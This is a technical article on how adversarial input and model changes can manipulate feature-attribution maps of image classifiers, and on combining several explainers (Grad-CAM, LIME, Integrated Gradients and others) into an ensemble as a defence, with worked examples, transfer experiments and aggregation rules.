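# Combining several attribution methods to resist manipulated explanations

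## How attribution maps are manipulated and what combining them is meant to prevent

An attribution map scores each feature of an input by how much it contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. For an image classifier, the features are usually pixels, and the map looks like a heat map laid over the photograph, which might be bright on a dog's face when the model outputs "dog". For a credit model, the features are columns such as income and age. Doctors, auditors and engineers use these maps to check whether a model relies on sensible evidence, because nobody can tell that directly from millions of weights. A method that produces these maps is called an explainer.

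Since 2017, researchers have shown that changes to a picture too small to notice can make its attribution map show almost anything without changing the model's answer. One proposed defence combines maps from several attribution methods, called members, into a single ensemble map. Researchers hope that a change tuned to fool one member will fail against the rest. Most of the evidence about this defence comes from image classifiers.

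### How explainers produce a map

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution for a model F and an input x with n features as a vector (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of feature i to the output F(x). It measures each contribution against a baseline x′, a reference input such as a black image that represents the absence of evidence. Not every method uses a baseline, and "contribution" means something slightly different in each of the seven methods below.

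The plain gradient differentiates the predicted class's score with respect to each input feature, so a pixel scores high if a tiny change in it would change the class score a lot. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes Guided Backpropagation as almost the same backward pass, except that it discards negative values at each ReLU, the standard unit of image networks, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) sends back "relevance" instead of a gradient. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes LRP as starting with relevance at the output and, layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it, roughly in proportion to what they supplied, so that the total stays constant down to the pixels.

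Gradients have a blind spot, which Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate with the one-ReLU function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, yet at x = 2 the function is flat and the gradient is zero, as if the feature had done nothing. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

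IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores then sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, and the feature in the example gets its full credit of 1. SmoothGrad is meant to reduce the speckle in raw gradient maps. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and averages their gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues saw little visible change beyond 50 copies.

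*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on a coarser scale. It takes the gradient of the class score with respect to the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which are grids of activations that preserve position in the image. It averages the gradient over each grid to get one weight per feature map, adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative values to zero. For VGG, a widely used image network, the result is a 14 × 14 grid, which is then enlarged to the size of the image. LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no access to the network's internals. It greys out random patches of an image, records the model's output for each altered copy, and fits a simple linear model to those outputs, with more weight on copies close to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the map.

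### The targeted input attack

An input attack changes the input slightly without changing the model. According to the survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), the earliest such attack on explainers appeared in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017). Ghorbani and colleagues searched for the change δ that makes the map differ most from the original while altering no pixel by more than ε and keeping the predicted class the same. On 512 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, the attack worked against the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which is related to LRP. Integrated Gradients was the hardest to manipulate. As a control, they added unoptimised random noise with ε = 8, and the resulting maps shared on average less than 30% of their 1,000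 highest-scoring pixels with the originals.

Most of Ghorbani and colleagues' attacks only disrupt the map. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the explainer reproduce a target map, a complete false map of the attacker's choosing. Write g(x) for the network's outputs, h(x) for the map and hᵗ for the target map. The attacker wants an altered image x_adv that looks like x, gets nearly the same outputs, and has a map close to hᵗ. To find it, Dombrowski and colleagues minimise

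L = ‖h(x_adv) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x_adv) − g(x)‖²

by gradient descent on the pixels. The first term pulls the map towards the target, the second holds the outputs in place, and γ sets the balance between them. Nothing in the formula penalises a visible change to the image. The search starts at the original picture, and Dombrowski and colleagues checked afterwards that the result still looked like it.

Gradient descent on L requires differentiating the map, which is often itself a derivative. The second derivative of a ReLU is zero almost everywhere, so the map provides no useful gradient for the search. Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with a softplus, (1/β) log(1 + e^{βx}), a smooth function that closely approximates the ReLU when β is large. They run a few thousand steps on the smooth network and then test the finished image on the original network.

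The manipulation worked on all six attribution methods tested, with 100 images each on a VGG network. The predicted class never changed, and the network's outputs typically changed by about a thousandth. In one case, a photograph of a dog produced the attribution map of a cat. In another, the map spelled out the words "this explanation was manipulated".

### Why the map moves when the output does not

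A small change to the input can shift the attribution from one feature to another without changing the output. The function f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), which a network can build from a single ReLU as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows how. At the input (1.00, 0.99), the output is 1.00 and only x₁ affects it under small enough changes, so the gradient is (1, 0). Lowering x₁ by 0.01 and raising x₂ by 0.01 keeps the output at 1.00 but changes the gradient to (0, 1), which gives all the credit to x₂.

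Other explainers react differently to the same nudge:

| Explainer | Map at (1.00, 0.99) | Map at (0.99, 1.00) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| SmoothGrad, noise of standard deviation 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) |
| LIME, four on/off samples weighted equally | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

The Integrated Gradients attribution flips when the gradient does, because the whole line from the baseline to the input lies on one side of the crease where x₁ = x₂. Its scores sum to 1.00 both times, so satisfying completeness does not prevent the flip. The SmoothGrad and LIME attributions barely change, because these methods sample the function on both sides of the crease.

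A ReLU network is a patchwork of such flat pieces, joined at a vast number of creases. Sarpong and Commey describe the prediction as piecewise linear and the attribution as piecewise constant, so the output is continuous across a crease but the gradient jumps. An input can cross creases even without an attacker. Smilkov and colleagues moved a real photograph a short way in a random direction. The start and end images looked identical, and the network classified every image in between correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel still varied widely along the way.

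Dombrowski and colleagues bound how much the gradient's direction can change while the output stays the same. The inputs that share one output value form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If an attacker moves an input along this surface, the output stays fixed, but the gradient turns at a rate set by the surface's curvature. For a network with softplus units, they prove that the gradient's direction changes by at most βC times the distance moved, where C depends on the weights. As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound grows without limit, which is consistent with the abrupt gradient changes at the creases in a ReLU network's surface.

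The number of features also affects how far an attacker can shift the gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues note that, to a first approximation, a small input change δ shifts the gradient by Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. A linear model has H = 0, so its gradient doesn't change. Their simplest vulnerable model passes a weighted sum through one curved function. If every feature in that model changes by ε in the worst direction, the scores shift by an amount proportional to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of length one with equal entries, that sum is the square root of the number of features, or about 388 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. But every score changes by the same factor, so a map rescaled to a fixed total would stay the same. The order of the features can change only if the function's gradient can point in more than one direction,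 as the gradient of max(x₁, x₂) can. In the simple model, the input change that shifts the gradient most also shifts the prediction most. Ghorbani and colleagues show that these two directions differ in deeper networks, which gives an attacker room to change the map while keeping the prediction.

### Three attackers and their motives

An attacker who does not know which explainer the defender uses has to attack one and hope that the change transfers, meaning that it also fools the defender's explainer. An attacker who knows the ensemble's members and their weights can replace h in the loss above with the ensemble map and attack it directly. This is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Rieger and Hansen (2020) proposed averaging explainers as a defence in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*. They considered both cases and gave the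 attacker full knowledge of the network in each.

An attacker who controls the model can also change the model itself. In the notation of Baniecki and Biecek, an input attack replaces x with x′, which changes the map but leaves the prediction about the same. Model manipulation replaces the model f with f′, which makes the maps misleading across a whole dataset while leaving the predictions about the same. Rieger and Hansen set this attacker aside as less realistic.

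That choice does not fit the motive they give. Their leading example is a company that wants to hide discriminatory hiring, a practice known as fairwashing. Baniecki and Biecek describe a similar case, in which a biased predictor of violent crime in US communities relies on the share of white residents. The attack makes an unrelated feature look more important to an auditor. A firm that wants to hide its model's use of race or sex normally owns the model, so it has no need to alter pixels. It would use input attacks only if an auditor had already frozen the model but let the firm prepare the test cases.

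Outsiders also have reasons to manipulate attribution maps. Someone who has fooled a classifier with an altered image may want the map to look normal so that nobody investigates. Ghorbani and colleagues worry about medical scans, where a doctor might use the map to decide where to take a biopsy. Even if the classifier diagnosed a tampered scan correctly, a misleading map could cause the doctor to biopsy the wrong place.

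### Measuring how far a map has moved

Tests of the defence repeatedly use three measures. All three compare two maps of the same size, a and b, usually after rescaling each map so that its scores sum to one.

Mean squared error is the average of (aᵢ − bᵢ)² over all features, and zero means the maps are identical. A 224 × 224 map that sums to one has an average score of about 0.00002 per pixel, so errors around a billionth are normal and are not by themselves evidence that two maps agree. Rieger and Hansen found, informally, that this measure tracks visible changes poorly, probably because a few extreme pixels dominate it.

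The Pearson correlation is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 when one map's scores can be obtained from the other's by multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant, and 0 when the two sets have no linear relation.

Overlap of the top 10% is the share of the highest-scoring tenth of features in one map that are also in the highest-scoring tenth of the other. This measure comes closest to how people read a heat map, which is by looking at the bright parts. Two unrelated maps would have an overlap of about 0.1 by chance.

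A manipulated map can be compared with the attacker's target map, to measure how close the attack came to its goal, or with the original map, to measure how much of the explanation survived. The choice matters because a map can stop resembling the original without coming to resemble the target. Rieger and Hansen compare with the target and subtract the similarity that existed before the attack, because some explainers produce similar maps whatever the image. They take a score of zero to mean that the attack did not change the map, but it means only that the map came no closer to the target.

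### Stability and faithfulness

All of these numbers measure stability, which is how little a map changes when the input changes slightly. Faithfulness is how well the map matches what the model responds to. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed an early version of the faithfulness requirement, called local fidelity, under which an explanation must correspond to the model's behaviour near the input. An explanation can easily be stable without being faithful. For example, an explainer that gives every pixel the same score, whatever the image, is perfectly stable but useless.

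Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradient maps before and after their attack are both correct, since each shows the network's sensitivity at its own input, and that sensitivity changes between two nearly identical pictures. On this view, a defender who makes the map more stable no longer reports the exact gradient at that input, and has to explain what the new map describes instead.

Sarpong and Commey give standard measures of stability and faithfulness. Max-sensitivity, the measure of stability, is the largest change in the map over all inputs within a chosen radius of the original. Infidelity, the measure of faithfulness, uses the map to predict how much the output will fall when features are reduced by given amounts, and averages the squared error of those predictions. How faithful a map looks therefore depends on the size of the reductions. In the earlier example of max(x₁,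 x₂) at (1.00, 0.99), the gradient map is (1, 0). If x₁ is reduced by 0.005, this map correctly predicts a fall of 0.005. If x₁ is reduced by 0.5, it predicts a fall of 0.5, but the output falls by only 0.01 because x₂ is then the larger value. An evenly split map of (0.5, 0.5) predicts falls of 0.0025 and 0.25, so it does worse on the small change and better on the large one. Sarpong and Commey conclude that stability and faithfulness are not strictly opposed, and that the real tension is between describing the model at a single point and describing it across a neighbourhood.

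### The idea of the defence

Each member of an ensemble calculates scores for the same model and input in a different way. A small change that moves the input across a crease can alter the plain gradient but may leave LIME's linear fit roughly unchanged, so a combination of the two, such as their average, moves only part of the way. An attacker who knows about the ensemble has to find one small change that moves every member towards the target map without changing the model's output, which should be harder than moving one. The same reasoning applies to ensembles that run a single explainer with several baselines or on several slightly altered copies of the input. Rieger and Hansen base their version on the hypothesis that attacks exploit places where the gradient varies sharply, and so transfer poorly between explainers. This reasoning holds only if the members have different weak points.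 In the two-feature example, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients flip at the same crease, so a change of 0.01 would make an ensemble of just those two produce the entire false map.

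## Choosing explainers that do not fail together

A defender can test whether two explainers share a weakness by attacking one and then running the other on the same altered image. Researchers did this in two experiments on image classifiers and reported both times that attacks carry over poorly, but the numbers support that conclusion less clearly.

### What the transfer experiments found

*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) presents an attack in which an outsider alters a photograph so that the classifier gets it wrong but the attribution map still looks normal. One term of the attack's loss pushes the image into a wrong class, and the other keeps its map close to that of the original photograph. No pixel may change by more than ε.

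The attack has a version for each of four explainers: the plain gradient, CAM, MASK and RTS. CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, weights the last layer's feature maps by the classifier's final weights instead of by gradients. MASK searches each image for the smallest region that makes the class score drop sharply when replaced with noise. RTS trains a second network to predict such regions directly.

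For the transfer test, they randomly selected images crafted against each explainer on ResNet, a common image network, and ran the other explainers on them. The table gives the average absolute difference per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the attacked image's map and the original's. A low number is good for the attacker. The last column is a control using PGD, a standard attack that changes the classifier's answer and ignores explanations.

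| Explainer run on the image | Attack on plain gradient | Attack on CAM | Attack on MASK | Attack on RTS | PGD (control) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

The diagonal shows that attacks work against the explainer they target. Each off-diagonal number has to be compared with the PGD control at the end of its row, because an attack that ignores explanations also leaves the map partly intact. In six of the twelve off-diagonal pairs, the attack does better than PGD, so Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that an attack on one explainer does about as well against another as PGD does holds only for some pairs.

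A simple score makes the pairs comparable:

transfer share = (control − transferred) / (control − direct)

This ratio is 0 when the attack does no better than the control and 1 when it does as well as a direct attack. For images crafted against CAM and explained with MASK, it is (0.28 − 0.18) / (0.28 − 0.09), or 53%. It is 43% from CAM to RTS, 42% from RTS to MASK, 32% from the plain gradient to MASK and 29% from RTS to CAM. CAM and RTS both depend on deep features of a ResNet, which may be why attacks transfer between them.

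Some of this could be an artefact. All three attacks aimed at other explainers left MASK's maps closer to normal than the PGD control did, so PGD may disturb MASK's maps unusually strongly. The 0.74 from MASK to RTS may be a misprint, since it would mean that the RTS map had almost inverted. Transfer also depends on direction, because attacks on CAM leave MASK's maps closer to normal than PGD does, while attacks on MASK leave CAM's maps further from normal than PGD does.

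The control, an attack that ignores explanations, is easy to leave out, but a result can look very different without it. *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* (2024) tested single patterns that fool a classifier when added to almost any image. On ImageNet photographs and a DenseNet classifier, patterns built to preserve CAM's maps left them an average distance of 0.17 from the originals, compared with 0.18 for a similar method that ignored explanations. The 0.17 alone would make the attack seem much better at preserving the maps than it was. The attack did preserve RTS's maps better, leaving them 0.07 or 0.08 from the originals, compared with 0.14 for the other method.

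Rieger and Hansen tested the other kind of attacker, who keeps the prediction and steers the map towards a false target. They attacked Guided Backpropagation on 100 images with the VGG16 network, then ran LRP on the manipulated images. For most images, the LRP map moved less towards the target than the Guided Backpropagation map did. They show this in a scatter plot without averages, and the appendix has similar plots for attacks on the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP.

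They judge transfer by the plot's diagonal, where both maps move equally. Any point where the untargeted map moves less than the targeted one counts as poor transfer, even if the attack carried over at 80% strength. The plots therefore show that transfer is incomplete, but not that it is small. Still, a defender might have expected Guided Backpropagation and LRP to fail together completely, because both use a modified backward pass.

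### Why low transfer is not safety

When transfer is low, an attack on one explainer tends not to work on the others. Some input could still change the explanations from all of them, and an attacker needs only one such input.

One attack can fool several explainers even when attacks on each one don't transfer to the others. Suppose, as an idealised case, that each member's map responds linearly to small changes. A change δ₁ drives member 1 to the false map and leaves member 2 alone, and δ₂ does the reverse, so transfer is zero in both directions. But an attacker can apply δ₁ + δ₂, which drives both members to the false map. If the two changes are perpendicular and equally long, their sum is only about 1.4 times as long as either. With four such members, the sum is twice as long as each change, which may still be invisible.

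So perfect non-transfer can make a joint attack easy. Conflict between members would stop the attacker, because any change that moved one member's explanation toward the attacker's target would move another's away from it. The 0.34 from MASK to CAM might hint at such conflict, but it is a single table entry, and the attack that produced it did not include CAM in its objective.

Real networks are only piecewise linear, so adding two attacks together may make both fail, but this needs to be tested. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who optimises against every explainer at once as an open problem for ensembles. An attacker who can alter the model may not need to combine attacks this way. In *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* (2020), one altered model fooled three explainers together.

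### Changes aimed at no explainer in particular

An attack that never optimises against a particular map might disturb several at once. The closest test is eXIAA, which Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, designed for an attacker who sees only the model's predictions and maps. It has no optimisation loop:

1. Find the class that the model ranks second for the original image, say "cat" for a photograph of a dog.
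2. Pick the image that the model most confidently assigns to that class.
3. Run the explainer on this cat image and keep the highest-scoring fraction of its pixel values.
4. Blend those values into the dog photograph at a low weight α.

The third step uses the same explainer that the attack is meant to disrupt, so eXIAA is less neutral than it appears. Pesce and colleagues also never ran one attacked image through several explainers. Their control, which adds Gaussian noise without using any explainer, gets closer to the question.

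The table gives the average change in the map, calculated as the sum of absolute differences divided by the sum of absolute scores in the original map. These figures are for α = 0.06 and the top 10% of pixel values. DeepLIFT SHAP is a variant of DeepLIFT that averages over several baselines. ViT-B16 is a transformer, while ResNet-18 is a convolutional network.

| Network and change | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT SHAP |
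| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, eXIAA | 61.3% | 57.5% | 52.8% |
| ResNet-18, noise | 52.2% | 54.2% | 49.9% |
| ViT-B16, eXIAA | 75.4% | 62.4% | 109.3% |
| ViT-B16, noise | 40.7% | 25.1% | 56.3% |

On ResNet-18, plain noise changes the maps nearly as much as the eXIAA attack does. With only the top 1% of values, noise changes DeepLIFT SHAP maps more than the attack, by 21.8% against 17.8%. At the setting in the table, the model's confidence shifted by the same 0.93 percentage points in all three ResNet-18 noise tests, which suggests that all three explainers received the same noisy images. If so, the same random noise changed all three maps by about half.

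That is a problem for an ensemble that has to keep its map stable. It is only weak evidence about an ensemble that just has to avoid showing a false map chosen by an attacker, because noise doesn't push the maps toward any particular target. All three explainers also propagate information backwards from the output to the pixels, so the result can't be generalized to Grad-CAM or LIME.

### Different names for the same map

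Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that SmoothGrad and a close variant of LIME give the same map, given enough samples. The pair may therefore not be a safe choice for an ensemble, even though SmoothGrad averages gradients and LIME fits a linear model to outputs.

The variant, C-LIME, is for continuous features. It draws altered copies from a Gaussian distribution centred on the input, where ordinary LIME switches features on and off. It weights all copies equally, fits only linear models, and has no penalty to keep the number of non-zero scores small. If SmoothGrad uses the same Gaussian, with covariance matrix Σ, both maps equal

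Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a))

in expectation, where a is a random altered copy and f(a) is the model's output for it. The proof has two short halves. The expression above is the standard least-squares solution for the slopes of a linear fit, which is what C-LIME computes. Stein's lemma, a result about Gaussian variables, says that cov(a, f(a)) equals Σ times the average gradient of f. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ leaves the average gradient, which is SmoothGrad.

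In the earlier max(x₁, x₂) example, C-LIME would therefore give the same map as SmoothGrad, (0.53, 0.47). LIME with on/off samples, the usual version for images, gave (0.505, 0.495), so the theorem doesn't cover it.

An ensemble with both SmoothGrad and C-LIME effectively counts one method twice, because any input that changes one explanation changes the other by the same amount, apart from sampling error. That error is much larger for C-LIME. In Agarwal and colleagues' bounds, the number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy grows logarithmically with the number of features for SmoothGrad and faster than linearly for C-LIME. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 features. In their experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than the bounds require, but SmoothGrad still converged faster. Adding C-LIME to an ensemble that already has SmoothGrad only adds computation and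 noise, and the noise could make the two methods look independent in a careless transfer test.

### What each kind of member uses, and what it costs

Zhang and colleagues suspect that attacks transfer poorly between explainers because each explainer captures only one aspect of the model. An attacker targeting one explainer would then only have to make the altered image look normal in that respect. If this explanation is right, the explainers in an ensemble should draw on different parts of the model's computation.

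| Kind of member | What it uses | Cost of one map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation, LRP | Signals sent back from the output to the pixels | One forward and one backward pass |
| SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | The same signals at many nearby or interpolated inputs | Tens of forward and backward passes |
| CAM, Grad-CAM | Activations of the last convolutional layer | One forward pass and at most a partial backward pass |
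| LIME | Outputs for altered copies of the input | One forward pass per copy, often about a thousand copies |
| MASK | Outputs for altered copies, guided by gradients | A separate search for every image |
| RTS | A second network trained to produce maps | One pass through that network, after training it |

RTS takes little compute because it does not use the classifier after training, but for the same reason it is doubtful that RTS describes the classifier accurately. CAM works only on networks with a particular final layer, a restriction that Grad-CAM removes.

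Rieger and Hansen left Integrated Gradients out of the ensemble they tested because it took about thirty times as much computation as their other methods. An attacker would face the same extra computation at every step of the search. Their attack on the ensemble ran for 1,500 steps, so the same attack on Integrated Gradients alone would take as much computation as about 45,000 plain-gradient steps. That will slow down a casual attacker, but it won't stop a determined one who has a graphics card and enough time.

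They also left out Grad-CAM, in this case because they wanted methods that earlier attacks had already broken. Activation-based members can still be attacked. In Zhang and colleagues' table, the direct attack on CAM brings its map to within 0.05 of normal, compared with 0.22 for PGD. Perturbation-based members aren't guaranteed to be safe either. Baniecki and Biecek distinguish attacks that need a neural network's internals from attacks that work on any model with visible outputs, and the second kind can target a member that doesn't use gradients.

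The choice of explainer also depends on the attacker's goal. When Zhang and colleagues tried to change the prediction while preserving the map, the plain gradient resisted best, as measured by the overlap between the regions highlighted before and after the attack. The explanation they offer uses Integrated Gradients, with the original photograph as the baseline for the attacked one. By completeness, the scores then sum to the change in the prediction, so their absolute values must sum to at least the size of that change. A large change in the prediction therefore requires large scores somewhere. The argument requires a baseline that the defender doesn't have, and Zhang and colleagues concede that the limit can be too loose to stop an attack. It also gives no protection against an attacker who keeps the prediction fixed.

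LRP, Grad-CAM and LIME would be a reasonable starting set, since they use backward signals, activations and outputs respectively. This set is a guess that needs testing, because no published transfer result covers all three together. Choosing different kinds of explainer may not prevent transfer. The highest transfer share in the table, from CAM to MASK, is between two different kinds, and Rieger and Hansen found incomplete transfer between two explainers of the same kind.

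### Picking one explainer secretly or at random

If attacks transfer poorly between explainers, a defender could use a single explainer that the attacker can't predict instead of combining several. Rieger and Hansen consider a defender who has a pool of explainers and either keeps the chosen one secret or draws one at random for each input. This takes no more computation than producing a single map.

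If an attack moves one of four explainers all the way to the false map and leaves the others unchanged, picking an explainer at random shows the false map a quarter of the time, while averaging all four always gives the false map a quarter of the weight. The average's squared error is 1/16 of the squared displacement, compared with an expected 1/4 for the random pick, so averaging reduces the error by a factor equal to the number of explainers. Random picking also becomes less safe when the attacker can try repeatedly. An attacker who submits ten altered images, with an explainer drawn anew for each, gets the false map at least once with probability 1 − (3/4)¹⁰, or 94%.

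If an attacker knows every explainer in the pool, picking one at random can become safer than averaging them. The attacker must make every explainer produce the false map to be sure of fooling a random pick, but can fool the average even if one explainer's map barely changes, as long as another overshoots enough to compensate.

Rieger and Hansen report that averaging explanations, even with the attacked method included, was more robust than switching to a different explainer. But their published average results come from attacks on each method directly, so they don't measure how well a randomly chosen explainer holds up when the attacker has targeted a different one.

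Keeping the choice of explainer secret also has practical problems. Grad-CAM produces smooth blobs and the plain gradient produces speckle, so anyone who sees a few maps can tell which explainer made them. With a random draw, a doctor who opens the same scan twice may get two different explanations. An auditor who has to justify a finding will also want to disclose how the map was made. Randomness is probably more useful for spot checks, where a sample of the inputs is run through a second explainer that the attacker can't predict.

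### Measuring transfer within a candidate set

A defender can run the following test before deciding how to combine explainers. It needs the model, the candidate explainers and about 100 images that the model classifies correctly.

1. Fix the attacker's goal and the largest allowed pixel change. Changing the prediction behind a normal map and steering the map behind a normal prediction are different attacks, and each needs its own table. The size of the change must be the same throughout. In Rieger and Hansen's tests, the images that attacked Guided Backpropagation had about four times the mean squared change of those that attacked the plain gradient.
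2. Attack each candidate alone. If the direct attack fails, strengthen it before going on, because a failed attack will also seem not to transfer.
3. Make control images with changes of the same size that ignore explanations. PGD suits attackers who change the prediction, and random noise suits those who keep it.
4. Run every candidate on every image and fill in a table like Zhang and colleagues', with one column per attack and one for the control. Measure the distance to the map that the attacker wants, which is either the original map or the false target.
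5. Compute the transfer share for each pair in both directions. Be wary where the control and the direct attack lie close together. In the plain-gradient row above they differ by only 0.06, so rounding alone can shift the share a lot.
6. Count the images on which one attack moved two or more candidates most of the way. An average can hide a handful of images that fool everything, and those are the ones that an attacker would keep.
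7. For each pair of candidates, add the two separate changes, scale the sum back to the allowed size and run both explainers again. If both maps now show what the attacker wants, the pair fails together, however low its transfer share.
8. Where transfer is high in both directions, drop the more expensive candidate. No published threshold says how high is too high, so choose one before looking at the results.

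With five candidates, this takes 500 attacks of 1,500 optimisation steps each, or 750,000 steps in total. Producing the 3,000 maps for the table takes little computing by comparison. If one of the five is Integrated Gradients and the others each need about as much computing as a plain gradient, Integrated Gradients accounts for nearly nine tenths of the computing, so it makes sense to screen the other four first.

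## Combining the maps into one

A defender has to make the members' maps comparable before combining them. Some explainers produce negative scores and others don't, their scores lie on different scales, and Grad-CAM's map is a coarse grid, while the plain gradient has one score per pixel. The defender must therefore decide how to treat signs, bring the maps to a common resolution and scale, and then apply a rule that combines them into one. Each step affects how far a single manipulated member can change the result.

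### Signs, resolution and scale

A negative value means different things in different maps. In Integrated Gradients or LIME, it marks a feature that lowered the class score. In a plain gradient, it means only that brightening the pixel would lower the class score, so a dog's black nose can have a negative gradient and still be evidence for "dog".

Rieger and Hansen (2019) kept only the positive scores for the ImageNet tests in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, and found that this made a negligible difference on their evaluation measures. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) take the absolute values of the scores in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*. *MESD* (2026), which proposes a fairness measure built on combined explanations, keeps the signs and divides each map by the sum of its absolute scores.

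If the defender keeps the signs, conflicting scores cancel when averaged. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) lists this as an advantage, because a feature whose direction is in dispute ends up with a low score. But an attacker can use the same cancellation to hide a feature. Suppose two members both give (0.5, 0.5), and the attacker changes one of them to (−0.5, 0.5). The signed mean is now (0, 0.5), which hides the first feature. If the defender instead keeps only positive scores and rescales them to sum to one, the manipulated map becomes (0, 1) and the mean is (0.25, 0.75). If the defender takes absolute values, the attack doesn't change the mean. However, absolute values hide whether a feature counted for or against a loan applicant, so they are less suitable for auditing a credit model than for showing which parts of an image affected a classifier's output.

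The maps also differ in resolution. A Grad-CAM map for VGG has 196 cells, and enlarging it to 224 × 224 pixels spreads each cell over 256 pixels. If a cell holds 5% of the map's total score, each of its pixels gets about 0.0002 of that total. A speckled gradient map may have 0.001 on a single pixel, so the brightest points of the average can come almost entirely from the gradient map, even though both maps have the same total. Pooling the fine maps down to the coarse grid avoids this but loses detail. *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (Xu, Anguita and colleagues, 2026) pools pixel scores into square patches before voting, and finds that voting rules don't always beat the best single explanation. The defender should handle the signs before pooling, because otherwise positive and negative pixels cancel inside each patch.

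To scale the maps, Rieger and Hansen divide each one by its total so that its scores sum to one. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), which averages feature scores from many fitted models, compares several ways of scaling and notes that none of them changes the order of features within a single map. Scaling does change how much each map counts in the average. Decker and colleagues divide by the largest score instead. This gives a map with one bright pixel and little else a total near 1, and a uniform map of 50,176 pixels a total of 50,176, so diffuse maps dominate the average.

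Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek (2024), in *NormEnsembleXAI*, tested other scalings with twelve explainers on a ResNet-18 network, using 500 ImageNet images. One subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, another subtracts the median and divides by the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores), and a third only divides by the standard deviation. They warn that subtracting the mean or median can flip signs. For example, if a map has only positive scores, subtracting the mean makes every score below it negative.

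Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues measured instability, for which lower is better, and the average single explainer scored 0.549. Averaging the maps reduced this to 0.325 with mean-and-deviation scaling and 0.314 with division alone. Median-and-interquartile scaling, known as robust scaling, raised it to 1.064. They attribute the increase to medians and interquartile ranges not being smooth functions. Sparse maps may be another cause. If most of a map's scores are close to zero, its interquartile range is tiny, and dividing by it gives that map a very large weight.

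All three of these scalings use constants that Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues computed for each explainer across the whole dataset. An attacker can therefore inflate one explainer's scores on a single image to increase that explainer's share of the average. Dividing each map by its own total prevents this.

### Why the mean beats the average member

The simplest rule is the plain mean of the normalised maps, which Rieger and Hansen call AGG-Mean. For J members with maps E₁, …, E_J it is

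Ē = (1/J) Σⱼ Eⱼ

They justify it with an identity from statistics. Suppose that a correct map r exists, which is itself a disputed assumption, and measure a map's error as its squared distance from r, added up over all features. Each member's deviation from r splits into two parts, Eⱼ − r = (Eⱼ − Ē) + (Ē − r). Squaring gives

‖Eⱼ − r‖² = ‖Eⱼ − Ē‖² + ‖Ē − r‖² + 2(Eⱼ − Ē)·(Ē − r)

Now average over the members. The factor Ē − r is the same for all of them, and the deviations Eⱼ − Ē add up to zero, so the last term disappears. What remains is

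average member error = error of the mean + spread of the members around the mean

The spread can't be negative, so the mean map is at least as accurate as the individual maps are on average, and more accurate unless all the maps are identical.

Take three features, a correct map r = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and three members:

| Map | Scores | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
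| Member 1 | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Member 2 | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Member 3 | (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Average of the three rows | | 0.073 | 0.053 |
| Mean map | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.020 | |

The identity holds, since 0.073 = 0.020 + 0.053. But the mean is only as accurate as either member 1 or member 2 alone. Member 3 made the ensemble worse, since averaging just the first two would have given (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which is exactly right.

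So the combined map is guaranteed to do at least as well as the average member, but not as well as the best one. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, prove a similar result for stability, that the sensitivity of a weighted average of two maps to small input changes is at most the weighted average of their sensitivities. They then say the combination is no more sensitive than any of its members alone, which doesn't follow.

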